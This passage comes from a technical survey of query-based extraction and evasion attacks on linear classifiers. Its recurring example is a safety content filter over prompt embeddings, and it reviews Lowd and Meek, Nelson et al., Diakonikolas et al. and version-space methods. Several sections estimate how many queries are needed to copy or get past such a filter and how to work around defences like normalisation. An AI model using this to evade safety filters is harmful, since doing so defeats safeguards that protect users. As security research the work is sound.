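|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 16 |
| 5 | 26.8% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 37.9% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 48.8% | 2.1 |

Doubling the length cuts the search from 1,000 queries to 16. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds in the previous subsection, which assume the learner queries only points on the sphere or in the ball.

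Dasgupta's paper contains a version of the same trick. He gives every point on his circle a third coordinate of 1 and adds a few points from a second circle, where the third coordinate is 0. In the extended notation (v, c), which stands for the query v/c, points with c = 0 are the limit of ever longer queries. Every candidate classifier splits the second circle in half, so a learner can quickly find where the split falls and use it to locate both labels on the first circle. This reduces the number of labels needed to the order of log(1/ε), but a learner who relies on natural inputs may have to collect an enormous number of them before finding any from the second circle.

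Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that far-away queries fail under even a tiny amount of noise. They measure noise as the share of ordinary inputs whose labels differ from those of the best linear classifier, and far-away points add almost nothing to that share. In 768 dimensions, a Gaussian embedding is more than twice the ordinary length with probability below 10⁻²⁶⁹, so every label beyond that length could be wrong without measurably changing the noise level. They argue that the learner then again needs close to 1/p queries to see one rare label.

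This kind of noise is adversarial. If the service flipped 1% of its answers at random, a learner sending long vectors would still see both labels about equally often. But an owner can easily produce adversarial noise, without affecting ordinary users, by answering "allowed" to every vector longer than real embeddings.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 also prevents the learner from using long vectors to find the rarer label. If the service does the scaling, a vector stretched a hundred times gets the same label as the original. If the service accepts only vectors that already have length 1, the learner can't send the stretched one.

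### A method that tolerates noise

Without far-away queries, the best a learner can hope for is to pay the 1/p cost once. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this is possible for Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm uses chosen-point queries on the order of

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε),

up to logarithmic factors, where polylog(1/ε) means a fixed power of log(1/ε). An earlier bound by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan, for inputs on the sphere, *multiplied* 1/p by d^1.5. A learner restricted to a pool of reasonable size cannot avoid multiplying 1/p by roughly d.

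The algorithm works even if no hyperplane fits the labels exactly. Let opt be the smallest share of inputs on which any linear classifier disagrees with the service's answers, and let p be the share of inputs that this best classifier gives the rarer label. The algorithm's copy disagrees with the service on at most O(opt) + ε of inputs, where O(opt) is a constant multiple of opt. If the service always answers by the sign of w·z + b, opt is zero.

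The algorithm first estimates p, the frequency of the rarer label. It starts with a guess of one half, tests each guess with random queries, and lowers it by a fifth whenever the label is rarer than guessed. If the guess falls to about ε, the algorithm stops and returns a copy that gives every input the common label. Otherwise, the estimate gives a range for the boundary's distance t from the origin, and the algorithm tries a grid of values in that range.

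For each value of t, the algorithm sends random inputs until it finds one with the rare label, x₀. It then queries points of the form √(1 − ρ²)·x₀ + ρg, where g is a fresh Gaussian vector and ρ is 1/t, or 1 if t is less than 1. With p = 0.001, a random blocked embedding lies on average only 0.28 standard deviations beyond the boundary. If x₀ is at that distance, the filter blocks about 62% of the new queries and allows the rest, so each answer is highly informative. The algorithm adds up the vectors g from blocked queries and subtracts those from allowed ones, and the total points roughly along w. This takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, whereas the same kind of average over ordinary random inputs would need about d/p.

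The next stage refines the estimate. In each round, the algorithm queries points close to the estimated boundary, using binary search to adjust the offset until both labels are common. It then uses the answers to correct the direction, which shrinks the bound on the angular error by a constant factor. Each round takes on the order of d queries, up to logarithmic factors. Finally, the algorithm compares the candidates from all values of t on a few more queries and returns a good one.

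The theorem shows how the number of queries grows but can't predict it for a particular filter. One step of the proof estimates a vector whose length is only guaranteed to be at least about e⁻¹⁹, and estimating a vector that short would take more than 10¹⁶ queries.

The O(opt) term also matters when the label is rare. The final comparison alone permits ten times the error of the best candidate. If opt is 0.05% and p is 0.1%, the guarantee permits at least 0.5% disagreement, so a copy that allows every prompt would meet it. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a result that finding a linear classifier with opt in place of O(opt) in the guarantee is computationally hard even with chosen-point queries, so that replacement isn't practical.

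Random label flips can also hide the rare label during the search. If a service with p = 0.001 flips 1% of its answers regardless of the input, only about one "blocked" answer in eleven is genuine. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) shows that flips concentrated near the boundary are much less harmful. The points falsely given the rare label are then mostly near the boundary, so their average still points towards it.

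### An attacker who already has an example

The 1/p term comes only from the search for rare-label inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that it disappears if the learner has another source of them, such as an existing dataset. The learner then needs a small number of random rare-label examples, which grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and on the order of d·polylog(1/ε) queries. The examples should be random because noise might have corrupted the labels around one particular point. If the service's answers contain no noise, one blocked prompt and one allowed prompt are enough to start a line search.

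A larger collection also reveals the direction of w before the attacker sends any queries. Mazumdar and colleagues analyse the simplest method, which is to average the rare-label examples. Common examples are spread around the whole distribution and say little about the boundary's direction, but rare ones are all displaced towards the same side. For Gaussian embeddings with p = 0.001, the displacement averages 3.37 standard deviations along w, and the other 767 directions contribute only random error. The angle θ between the average of n examples and w is therefore given roughly by

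tan θ = √(767/n) / 3.37.

One example gives an angle of about 83 degrees, which is hardly better than a guess. A hundred give 39 degrees and a thousand give 15. A thousand examples also lower the minimum number of queries for an error of 0.01 from 5,097 to about 3,570, by the earlier formula for an attacker with prior knowledge. The estimate assumes the examples are a random sample of what the filter blocks, but a public collection of unsafe prompts may differ systematically from such a sample.

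A collection of prompts that roughly matches what a content filter blocks is enough to find a first blocked prompt. The filter's purpose is public, and so are many examples of what it should block. If the filter blocks 70% of the prompts in such a collection, five chosen at random will include at least one blocked prompt with probability 99.8%. Reaching the same probability with random traffic, of which the filter blocks a fraction p = 0.001, would take about 6,000 queries.

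The need to search for a first example helps protect a classifier when outsiders don't know what triggers the rare label. A company might train a classifier to flag prompts about an unannounced product, or transactions that match a fraud pattern known only to its investigators. An attacker would then have no examples to start from. An ordinary safety filter lacks this protection, so its owner should leave out the 1/p term when setting a query limit.

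## Measuring the weights one at a time by line search

An attacker who has one blocked and one allowed input can start measuring the filter's weights, most simply one coordinate at a time. Lowd and Meek (2005) designed this method in *Adversarial Learning* for spammers, who want to get a message past a filter but don't need a copy of it. Getting a message through can take far fewer queries than copying the filter.

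### The cheapest input that gets through

In Lowd and Meek's ACRE problem, the attacker can ask for the label of any vector and starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows. A cost function measures how far each input falls short of what the attacker would like to send. The goal is to find an allowed input with the lowest cost, or one whose cost is at most k times the lowest.

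Lowd and Meek mostly study linear costs. The attacker has an ideal input x*, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays a price cᵢ for each unit of change in coordinate i:

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the classifier blocks every input with w·x above 1 (an intercept of −1). The ideal input (1, 0, 0) scores 2, so the attacker has to lower the score by 1. The attacker can lower the first coordinate by 0.5, raise the second by 1, or lower the third by 2. If every coordinate costs 1 per unit of change, the first option has the lowest cost. If the first coordinate instead costs 4 per unit, the second option has the lowest cost, at 1 compared with 2 for each of the others. Combining changes never reduces the cost further, because changing the coordinate with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/cᵢ lowers the score most per unit of cost.

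The attacker therefore only needs to know which coordinate has the highest ratio and how far to move along it. If the attacker has no preference among inputs, they can send the allowed input they already have without making any queries.

A penalty for changing each coordinate makes more sense for a spam filter whose features are words than for the content filter, whose users care about the wording of a prompt and not the 768 numbers an encoder computes from it. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to build arbitrary vectors or define penalties for them. But their method for continuous features starts by estimating the weights, and this step works as an extraction attack whatever the penalties are.

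### From one changed label to all the weights

First, the attacker looks for a coordinate that can change the label. Starting from the blocked input, they change its coordinates one at a time to match the allowed input. The label must change at some step, and the coordinate changed at that step must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries. A binary search for a point where the label changes would take only about log₂ d queries, or ten for the content filter.

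In the example, the blocked input (1, 0, 0) and the allowed input (0, 0, 0) differ only in the first coordinate, so the first weight is nonzero. It is positive because the blocked input has the larger first coordinate. Labels don't reveal the length of w, so the attacker can set this weight to 1.

Next, the attacker bisects between the two inputs and finds the boundary at 0.5, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attacker then steps back one unit into the allowed region, to (−0.5, 0, 0). In the attacker's units the first weight is 1, so the score there is exactly 1 below the threshold. Without this step, the next search would start on the boundary and cross it immediately, whatever the weight.

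From this point, the attacker moves along each of the other axes until the label changes. If it changes at distance t along axis i, then wᵢt = 1, so wᵢ = 1/t.

- On the second axis, the attacker tries −1, −2 and −4. The classifier allows the first two and blocks the third, and bisection between −2 and −4 closes in on −2. The weight is −1/2.
- On the third axis, the classifier allows 1, 2 and 4 and blocks 8. Bisection closes in on 4, so the weight is 1/4.

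The result is (1, −1/2, 1/4), which is the original weight vector divided by 2. The boundary point (0.5, 0, 0) gives a threshold of 0.5, also half the original.

The method works because the searches have found three boundary points, (0.5, 0, 0), (−0.5, −2, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 4), and three points determine a plane. In d dimensions, any d boundary points in general position determine the hyperplane, so the attacker could search along other lines, but searching along the axes makes the equations easy to solve.

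Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't stop a line-search attack. If the service does the scaling, it labels z by the sign of w·z + b‖z‖. Each boundary point still gives a linear equation in w and b, with coefficients z and ‖z‖ that the attacker knows, and d independent equations determine w and b up to scale.

### Precision and the number of queries

Bisection never finds the boundary exactly. For a chosen ε, Lowd and Meek's algorithm bisects until the first point's score is within ε/4 of the threshold, so after the step back the gap is between 1 and 1 + ε/4. The search along each axis then finds the crossing to within a factor of 1 + ε/4. The combined error is at most a factor of (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8, so every weight is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε.

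This guarantee also limits the angular error θ. If each weight is off by at most ε times its size, the whole vector is off by at most ε‖w‖, so sin θ ≤ ε. The converse is false, because a copy can have a tiny angular error and still get its smallest weights completely wrong.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and most of the content filter's weights are within a factor of four of the first one measured. Each of the other 767 coordinates then takes two queries to find the direction in which the label changes, about three to find an interval that contains the crossing, and nine to bisect it. The total is about 10,700 queries, roughly twice the 5,097 that the counting argument requires for an angular error of 0.01.

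Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the method generally takes on the order of d log(1/(aε)) queries, where a is the smallest relative weight, min |wᵢ|/‖w‖. Small weights take more queries to measure because their crossings are far away. If the filter's 768 weights came from a Gaussian distribution, a would typically be about 0.00006, and the formula (with logarithms to base 2 and no constant) would give about 15,900 queries. This figure is pessimistic because the formula treats every weight as if it were the smallest.

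A weight of zero has no crossing, so the algorithm also needs a cut-off δ. It tests the two points at distance 1/δ in either direction, and if they have the same label, it records the weight as zero. An attacker who only wants a small angular error can set the cut-off fairly high. Recording every weight below 1% of the root-mean-square weight as zero rotates the weight vector by at most 0.01 radians, however many such weights there are.

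A spammer can set δ even higher. Lowd and Meek observe that δ can be the smallest ratio between two prices, because a coordinate with a weight below that cut-off can't have the highest ratio of weight to price. With equal prices, δ is 1, and the algorithm ignores every weight smaller than the first one it measured. In the example, the classifier allows all four test points at distance 1 from (−0.5, 0, 0), so the attacker records the weights as (1, 0, 0). That vector is 29 degrees from the true one, but it identifies the right coordinate to change. One more line search, starting from the ideal input, then finds an allowed input whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest.

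An owner might try to stop the long searches by rejecting vectors with unusually large coordinates. The attacker can get around this by stepping back less than one unit. A step of 0.01 makes every crossing a hundred times closer. The first bisection then has to be a hundred times finer, but that adds only seven queries in total. How small the step can be depends on how finely the service distinguishes one vector from another.

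### Two tests of the method

Tramèr and colleagues needed at most 5,650 queries for the method to work well on any of their models. Their average of 2,050 is about fifty queries per parameter, compared with the fourteen estimated above. Fifty halvings nearly reach the precision limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, so many of those queries presumably added precision that an attacker who only wants matching labels does not need.

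With small budgets, line search did worse than repeatedly retraining a copy on points near its boundary. Once the budget covered a search in every dimension, line search was clearly the most efficient method tested. This is probably because an attacker who stops halfway through the coordinates knows nothing about the remaining weights, while retraining gradually improves the estimates of all of them.

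They also say that the method doesn't apply to classifiers with more than two labels, and that it fails when the service computes the features itself, because the attacker then can't move along one axis at a time. In their experiments, having the service convert categories into sets of on/off features made no major difference to the accuracy of the retraining method.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the line-search method again on three standard datasets and measured the distance between the original and recovered weight vectors. The last column shows that distance as an angle, assuming both vectors have length 1.

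| Dataset | Queries | Vector error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 4.1° |
| Breast Cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 9.3° |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 38.8° |

The paper reports 970 queries for Breast Cancer in its text and 940 in its table. The difference is too small to matter, but the errors are large. If the classifier is homogeneous and inputs are spread equally in all directions, a copy at an angle of 38.8 degrees mislabels more than one input in five.

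A shortage of queries doesn't explain the error on Digits. The dataset has 64 features, so the method used about 29 queries per weight, twice the estimate for ε = 0.01. If every weight had been correct to within 1%, the vector error would have been at most about 0.01, so the settings or the implementation must have been looser than that. A cut-off may have discarded weights that mattered, or the search may have stopped at a fixed absolute tolerance instead of a relative one. If the first weight measured is a hundredth of the largest, the crossing for the largest is at 0.01, and stopping within 0.001 of it leaves an error of about 10% in the largest weight.

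On the same datasets, another learner reached an error of 0.01 with 1.67 to 3.19 times fewer queries, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the method isn't designed to minimise this kind of error. They also point out that line search works only if the answers contain no noise, because one wrong answer early in a bisection sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

### Features that are only on or off

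Many spam filters use features that record only whether a word is present. An encoder whose output is rounded to one bit per coordinate produces the same kind of input. Bisection is impossible on such inputs because a feature has no values between "on" and "off".

For arbitrary rules on such features, the ACRE problem can be intractable. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that allows only two inputs. If the attacker knows one but prefers the other, they can find it only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of inputs.

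Linear classifiers have more structure, but even finding out whether a feature matters can be hard. A feature matters if some pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different labels. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target.

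A subset-sum problem becomes a classifier when each number on the list is the weight of a feature, the target is the threshold, and one extra feature has a weight between 0 and 1. The extra feature can change a label only if the other features bring the score to the threshold, or less than 1 below it. Their weights are whole numbers, so they must reach the threshold exactly. The extra feature can therefore change a label if and only if some of the numbers add up to the target.

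Suppose three features have weights 3, 5 and 8, and an extra feature has weight 0.5. If the threshold is 11, the features with weights 3 and 8 reach it exactly, and adding the extra feature raises the score to 11.5, which blocks the input. If the threshold is 12, the nearest sums of the first three weights are 11 and 13, so the extra feature never changes a label even though its weight isn't zero.

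NP-completeness concerns computing time, but an exact copy can also require an enormous number of queries. Consider a filter with twenty features that blocks any input with more than ten of them on. For each of the 184,756 combinations of exactly ten features, some other linear classifier blocks that combination too but otherwise gives the same labels as the filter. It gives those ten features slightly more weight than the rest. The attacker must query every one of these combinations to rule out all such classifiers. An approximate copy avoids this problem, since each of these classifiers disagrees with the filter on only one of about a million possible inputs.

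The spammer can avoid it too. Lowd and Meek give an algorithm for the case where every change to the ideal input costs the same, so the cost is just the number of features changed. It starts from the known allowed input and repeatedly makes two kinds of improvement:

1. It undoes any single change if the input stays allowed.
2. It replaces any two changes with one new change if the input stays allowed.

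Each improvement lowers the cost by one. When none is left, the cost is at most twice the minimum.

To see why, suppose the allowed input with the fewest changes has m, and the algorithm has stopped at an input with more than 2m. Let G be the amount by which the ideal input's score exceeds the threshold. The m changes together lower the score by at least G, so the best of them lowers it by at least G/m. Undoing any one change in the algorithm's input gets it blocked, so the remaining changes together lower the score by less than G. There are at least 2m of these, and if we group 2m of them into m pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than G/m. The algorithm could have replaced that pair with the best of the m changes, so it wouldn't have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two inputs share.

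### The spam study

Lowd and Meek tested this algorithm on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 on/off features. One filter was a naive Bayes model, which treats the features as independent evidence, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which for two labels is the same as logistic regression. Each filter's threshold was low enough to block 10% of legitimate email.

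The simulated attacker started with one spam message and one legitimate message. They didn't know the full list of features and could add or remove only the words on one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
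|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

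In over half of the runs, the attacker found a message within 17% of the lowest possible cost. The worst result was 50% above the minimum, while the proof allows up to 100% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker found no word that changed the label. The attacker could swap only words in the body of the message, and in those runs other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek suggest that a real spammer could edit the subject line or start from a different pair of messages.

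Two shortcuts greatly reduced the query counts. With 23 changes and 23,000 words, testing every replacement of two changes by one would take about 5.8 million queries in a single pass. Lowd and Meek's version does not retest replacements that have already failed, and it tests only enough pairs to guarantee that at least one is average or worse. They say they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knows the domain could use significantly fewer queries.

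The attacker uses fewer queries than copying the filter would take, mostly by ignoring features. By the counting bound, copying all 290,000 weights to within 0.01 radians would take at least 1.9 million queries. Copying the weights of 1,000 words would take at least 6,600, which isn't far below the 9,000 or 10,000 that the attacker typically needed to get past the maximum entropy filter.

### Evasion without a copy

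Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the weights first and then uses them to find an input that evades the classifier with little change. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker can find such an input without estimating the weights. They studied classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex set. This family includes linear classifiers, for which both sets are convex, and anomaly detectors that allow inputs inside a sphere and flag those outside it.

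Suppose the blocked set is convex and the costs are linear. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input, and each of the diamond's 2d corners differs from the ideal input in only one coordinate. If the classifier blocks every corner, it blocks the whole diamond, so the lowest cost of an allowed input is above C. If it allows any corner, the attacker has found an allowed input with cost C. The attacker can therefore bisect on C, using at most 2d queries per round.

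An attacker who has no allowed example can start by trying larger and larger diamonds, multiplying the starting cost by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on until the classifier allows a corner. Here too, distant queries quickly reveal the missing label.

The number of rounds, L, depends on the required precision. If the attacker's initial upper and lower bounds on the cost differ by a factor of 1,000 and the final cost must be within 1% of the minimum, L is 10. With d = 768, the search then takes at most 15,360 queries.

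Nelson and colleagues reduce the number of queries with a mixed search. The attacker picks one direction and bisects along it for about √L steps, which gives much tighter bounds, then tests the other directions at the new lower bound. If the classifier blocks all of them, the bounds hold and the attacker has saved most of the queries for those steps. If it allows one, the attacker can discard every direction that is still blocked at that bound. The search takes on the order of L + √L·d queries, compared with L·d for Lowd and Meek's method. Any method needs at least d or L queries, whichever is larger, to guarantee success on every classifier with a convex blocked set.

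The advantage is small for the content filter at this precision. When L is 10, the paper's proof gives a worst case of about 12,300 queries for the mixed search, which is more than the estimated 10,700 for a full copy. The √L factor would matter more if the attacker needed a much more precise answer.

Nelson and colleagues also suggest that, for a linear classifier, the attacker can skip up to half of the directions by searching only towards the known allowed input. This shortcut can miss the cheapest change. In the earlier example with prices (4, 1, 1), the cheapest change to (1, 0, 0) is to raise the second coordinate by 1. An attacker who started from the allowed input (−5, −3, 0) would never try this, because that input's second coordinate is lower than the ideal input's. The best remaining option would cost 2, twice the minimum.

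If an attacker knows only that the allowed set is convex, the problem is much harder. The paper's method then takes on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for d = 768. The problem is also hard if the attacker knows only that the blocked set is convex and distance is measured in a straight line. Finding an allowed input within twice the minimum distance can then take more than 10⁴⁷ queries in 768 dimensions.

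Neither figure protects the content filter, because the attacker knows that it is linear. Both sides of a hyperplane are convex, so the search that needs fewer queries works for linear costs. For straight-line distance, the nearest allowed point lies directly across the boundary in the direction of −w, and an attacker with a good copy of the filter can calculate it without further queries.

All these searches require chosen vectors, which Nelson and colleagues concede are generally difficult to produce from real objects such as emails. An attacker who can produce them needs very few queries to evade the filter, unless the evading input must be almost as close as possible to the original blocked one. Ten steps of bisection between a blocked input and an allowed one find an allowed point within a thousandth of their separation from the boundary. A limit of a few thousand queries might prevent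 precise copying of the filter, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of evasion.

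## Halving the set of remaining candidates

Line search takes roughly twice the minimum number of queries, partly because it measures small weights as carefully as large ones, although errors in small weights hardly affect the angle. A learner can use fewer queries by choosing each one so that its label splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. These methods assume a homogeneous classifier, so the intercept b is zero until the last subsection.

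### How an answer cuts the version space

A query z divides the candidate weight vectors along the plane through the origin perpendicular to z, and the service's answer eliminates the candidates on one side.

To make the plane pass through a particular candidate c, the learner sends a vector at right angles to c. This vector lies on the boundary of the classifier with weights c. For example, if c = (0.6, 0.8), the learner can send (−0.8, 0.6). Candidates on one side of c, such as (0.5, 0.87), would block this vector, and candidates on the other side, such as (0.7, 0.71), would allow it. If c is near the middle of the version space, either answer eliminates a large part of that space.

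### The centroid argument

The set contains all weight vectors of length at most 1 that are consistent with the answers so far. It starts as the whole unit ball. Each answer removes the part on one side of a plane, so the set stays convex. Its fraction of the ball's volume equals the remaining directions' fraction of the sphere's surface area.

The centroid is the average of all points in the set. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through it leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or 36.8%, on each side. The most uneven split comes from cutting a cone parallel to its base. In d dimensions the centroid lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the piece containing the tip has (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. That is 4/9 for a triangle and just above 1/e for d = 768.

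A query at right angles to the centroid therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or 63.2%, whatever the answer. After q such queries, at most (1 − 1/e)^q remains. A cap of angle θ holds at most ½(sin θ)^(d−1) of the sphere, and the remaining share falls to that level once

q ≥ [(d − 1) log₂(1/sin θ) + 1] / log₂(1/(1 − 1/e)).

The expression in square brackets is the counting bound. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* points out that, for Gaussian inputs, this bound applies even to copies that aren't linear classifiers. The denominator is 0.66, so centroid queries need about 1.51 times as many answers as the counting bound to shrink the set this far. For the filter, that is about 7,700 queries at θ = 0.01. The number of queries grows as d log(1/θ), or equivalently d log(1/ε) when the disagreement ε is θ/π.

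The argument also applies beyond classifiers. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) uses it to find a hidden ranking of n items. This takes on the order of n log n rounds, and each round removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume.

Computing the volume of such a set exactly is #P-hard when the dimension isn't fixed, as *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) notes, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Randomised algorithms can approximate the volume, and a learner can approximate the centroid by averaging random points from the set. *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries* (2022) shows that a cut through a good enough approximation of the centroid still leaves a constant share of the volume on each side.

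However, in high dimensions the plane must pass very close to the centroid to guarantee a large cut. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) shows that a plane that misses the centroid cuts off at least a share (1 − λ)^d/e of the set. For a cone, λ is the distance by which the plane misses, divided by the distance from the centroid to the tip. In d = 768 dimensions, a miss of 0.1% lowers the guaranteed share from 37% to 17%, and a miss of 1% lowers it to 0.02%.

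### Why a small version space can still be long

Shrinking the volume doesn't necessarily make the copy accurate. Suppose d = 3 and every query has a zero in its third coordinate. The answers then depend only on the first two weights, so the learner finds out nothing about the third.

The learner can still halve the version space with every query. The first answer leaves a hemisphere and the second leaves half of that, with every cut running from pole to pole like the cuts between segments of an orange. After twenty queries, the remaining sliver covers less than a millionth of the sphere. A round cap of the same area would determine the weight vector to within 0.11 degrees, but the sliver still reaches from pole to pole, so two candidates in it can point in almost opposite directions.

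Those queries can all be at right angles to the centroid, so the centroid argument alone doesn't bound the angular error. A thin version space also makes the centroid harder to approximate. *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries* notes that a cut can leave the version space so thin in some direction that sampling from it takes too many random points.

In 768 dimensions, many vectors are at right angles to any given candidate, and the learner has to choose among them. In two dimensions there is only one, apart from its sign, and the remaining candidate directions always form a single arc, so the problem of thin sets can't arise.

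### Cutting across the longest direction

One solution is to approximate the version space by a simpler shape and always cut it across its longest direction. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, use the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of consistent weight vectors and has its centre μ on the unit sphere. The ellipsoid consists of the vectors w with

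(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) ≤ 1,

where the matrix Σ describes its shape. It lies entirely on the correct side of an earlier query z with label y (+1 or −1) when

y(z·μ) ≥ √(zᵀΣz).

If z has length 1, the left side is the distance from the centre to the query's plane and the right side is the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction. Finding the largest ellipsoid that satisfies all these conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

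Any query perpendicular to μ cuts the ellipsoid in half, because for each w in the ellipsoid, its mirror image 2μ − w is also in the ellipsoid, on the other side of the plane. The algorithm picks the query z that maximises zᵀΣz among unit vectors perpendicular to μ, so it cuts the ellipsoid across the widest of those directions.

Suppose μ = (1, 0, 0) and the ellipsoid extends 0.2 in either direction along the second axis but only 0.01 along the third. The queries (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both halve its volume. The algorithm sends (0, 1, 0) because it halves the long axis, while (0, 0, 1) would leave that axis at full length and make the set even thinner.

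This doesn't prove that the angular error shrinks at any particular rate. Halving one ellipsoid doesn't limit the size of the next one, which, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge, may lie in an entirely different region. The evidence for the method is experimental. They drew random weight vectors with d = 25, 50 and 75, gave the learner one example of each label, and measured the distance between the true and estimated unit vectors. After m queries this error was approximately

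exp(−m/(2d)).

Solving for m gives 2d ln(1/error) queries, about 39% more than the counting bound. If the formula also holds at d = 768, the filter would need about 7,070 queries to reach an error of 0.01.

They compared this with uncertainty sampling, which queries a random vector at right angles to the current estimate. With d = 25 and a target error of 0.0001, the ellipsoid method needed less than 3% as many queries. By the formula above, it would have needed about 460, so uncertainty sampling would have needed over 15,000. The published error curves stop at 1,000 queries, so the 3% figure must come from longer runs or extrapolation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the longest direction, because uncertainty sampling took its estimate from a support vector machine (another way to fit a linear classifier) rather than from the centre of an ellipsoid.

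The method's main drawback is computing time, because the learner solves a new optimisation problem after each answer. To save time, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues aligned the ellipsoid's axes with the coordinate axes. With 5,000 past queries, solving the problem once then took 14 seconds for d = 100 and 35 seconds for d = 200. If the time keeps growing in proportion to both the dimension and the number of queries, copying the filter would take roughly a week with their 2015 software. The learner can shorten this by sending several queries at once, one for each of the ellipsoid's longest axes.

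### Solving the problem one plane at a time

The other solution is to work only in two dimensions, where the version space can't become thin. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) uses a version of this approach called dimension coupling. It has a variant for noisy answers, but without noise it reduces to ordinary bisection.

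The learner picks two perpendicular unit vectors and queries only points in the plane they span. The labels then depend only on w's projection onto that plane, and the learner finds the projection's direction by bisection, halving the arc of possible directions with each answer. After m answers the arc is 2π/2^m long, so its midpoint is within π/2^m of the true direction, and ⌈log₂(π/ε)⌉ queries bring the error to at most ε. The learner then replaces the two vectors with the direction it found and repeats with another pair. After d − 1 planes, one vector is left, which is the learner's copy of w.

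Suppose w = (2, 1, 2)/3. Its projection onto the first two coordinates points along (2, 1), at an angle of 26.6 degrees to the first axis. The learner tests whether this angle is larger than m by sending (−sin m, cos m, 0). A reply of "blocked" means the angle is larger than m.

| Answers so far | Angle tested | Vector sent | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | (0, 1, 0) | blocked | 0° to 180° |
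| 2 | 90° | (−1, 0, 0) | allowed | 0° to 90° |
| 3 | 45° | (−0.707, 0.707, 0) | allowed | 0° to 45° |
| 4 | 22.5° | (−0.383, 0.924, 0) | blocked | 22.5° to 45° |
| 5 | 33.8° | (−0.556, 0.831, 0) | allowed | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| 6 | 28.1° | (−0.471, 0.882, 0) | allowed | 22.5° to 28.1° |
| 7 | 25.3° | (−0.428, 0.904, 0) | blocked | 25.3° to 28.1° |
| 8 | 26.7° | (−0.450, 0.893, 0) | allowed | 25.3° to 26.7° |

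The midpoint is 26.0 degrees, which gives the direction (0.899, 0.439, 0). The second plane contains this vector and the third axis. The angle between this vector and w is 41.8 degrees, and eight more answers narrow it to between 40.8 and 42.2 degrees. The learner takes the midpoint, 41.5 degrees, and obtains (0.673, 0.329, 0.662). After 16 queries, this copy is 0.52 degrees from the true vector w, which is (0.667, 0.333, 0.667).

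### How errors add up across planes

Each plane uses a slightly wrong direction from the planes before it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the error in every plane is at most ε, and ε is at most 5/18, the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1). This holds for any order of pairing. In the example, the bound is 7 degrees, over ten times the actual error.

For the filter, a final error of 0.01 requires the error in each plane, ε, to be 0.0000026. This takes 21 queries in each of 767 planes, or 16,107 in total. Chen and colleagues describe the count as growing with d log(1/ε). For a fixed final error, their theorem gives d log(d/final error), which grows slightly faster with d than the counting bound.

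The geometry allows a better guarantee. In each plane, the learner keeps the direction it found and drops the one perpendicular to it. The dropped directions and the final copy are all perpendicular to one another, so they form a complete set of axes. If w has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives

sin²θ = Σ (ℓⱼ sin δⱼ)²,

where ℓⱼ is the length of w's projection onto plane j and δⱼ is the angular error in that plane. In the example, the two planes contribute 0.410 and 0.327 degrees, which combine to the 0.52 degrees found above.

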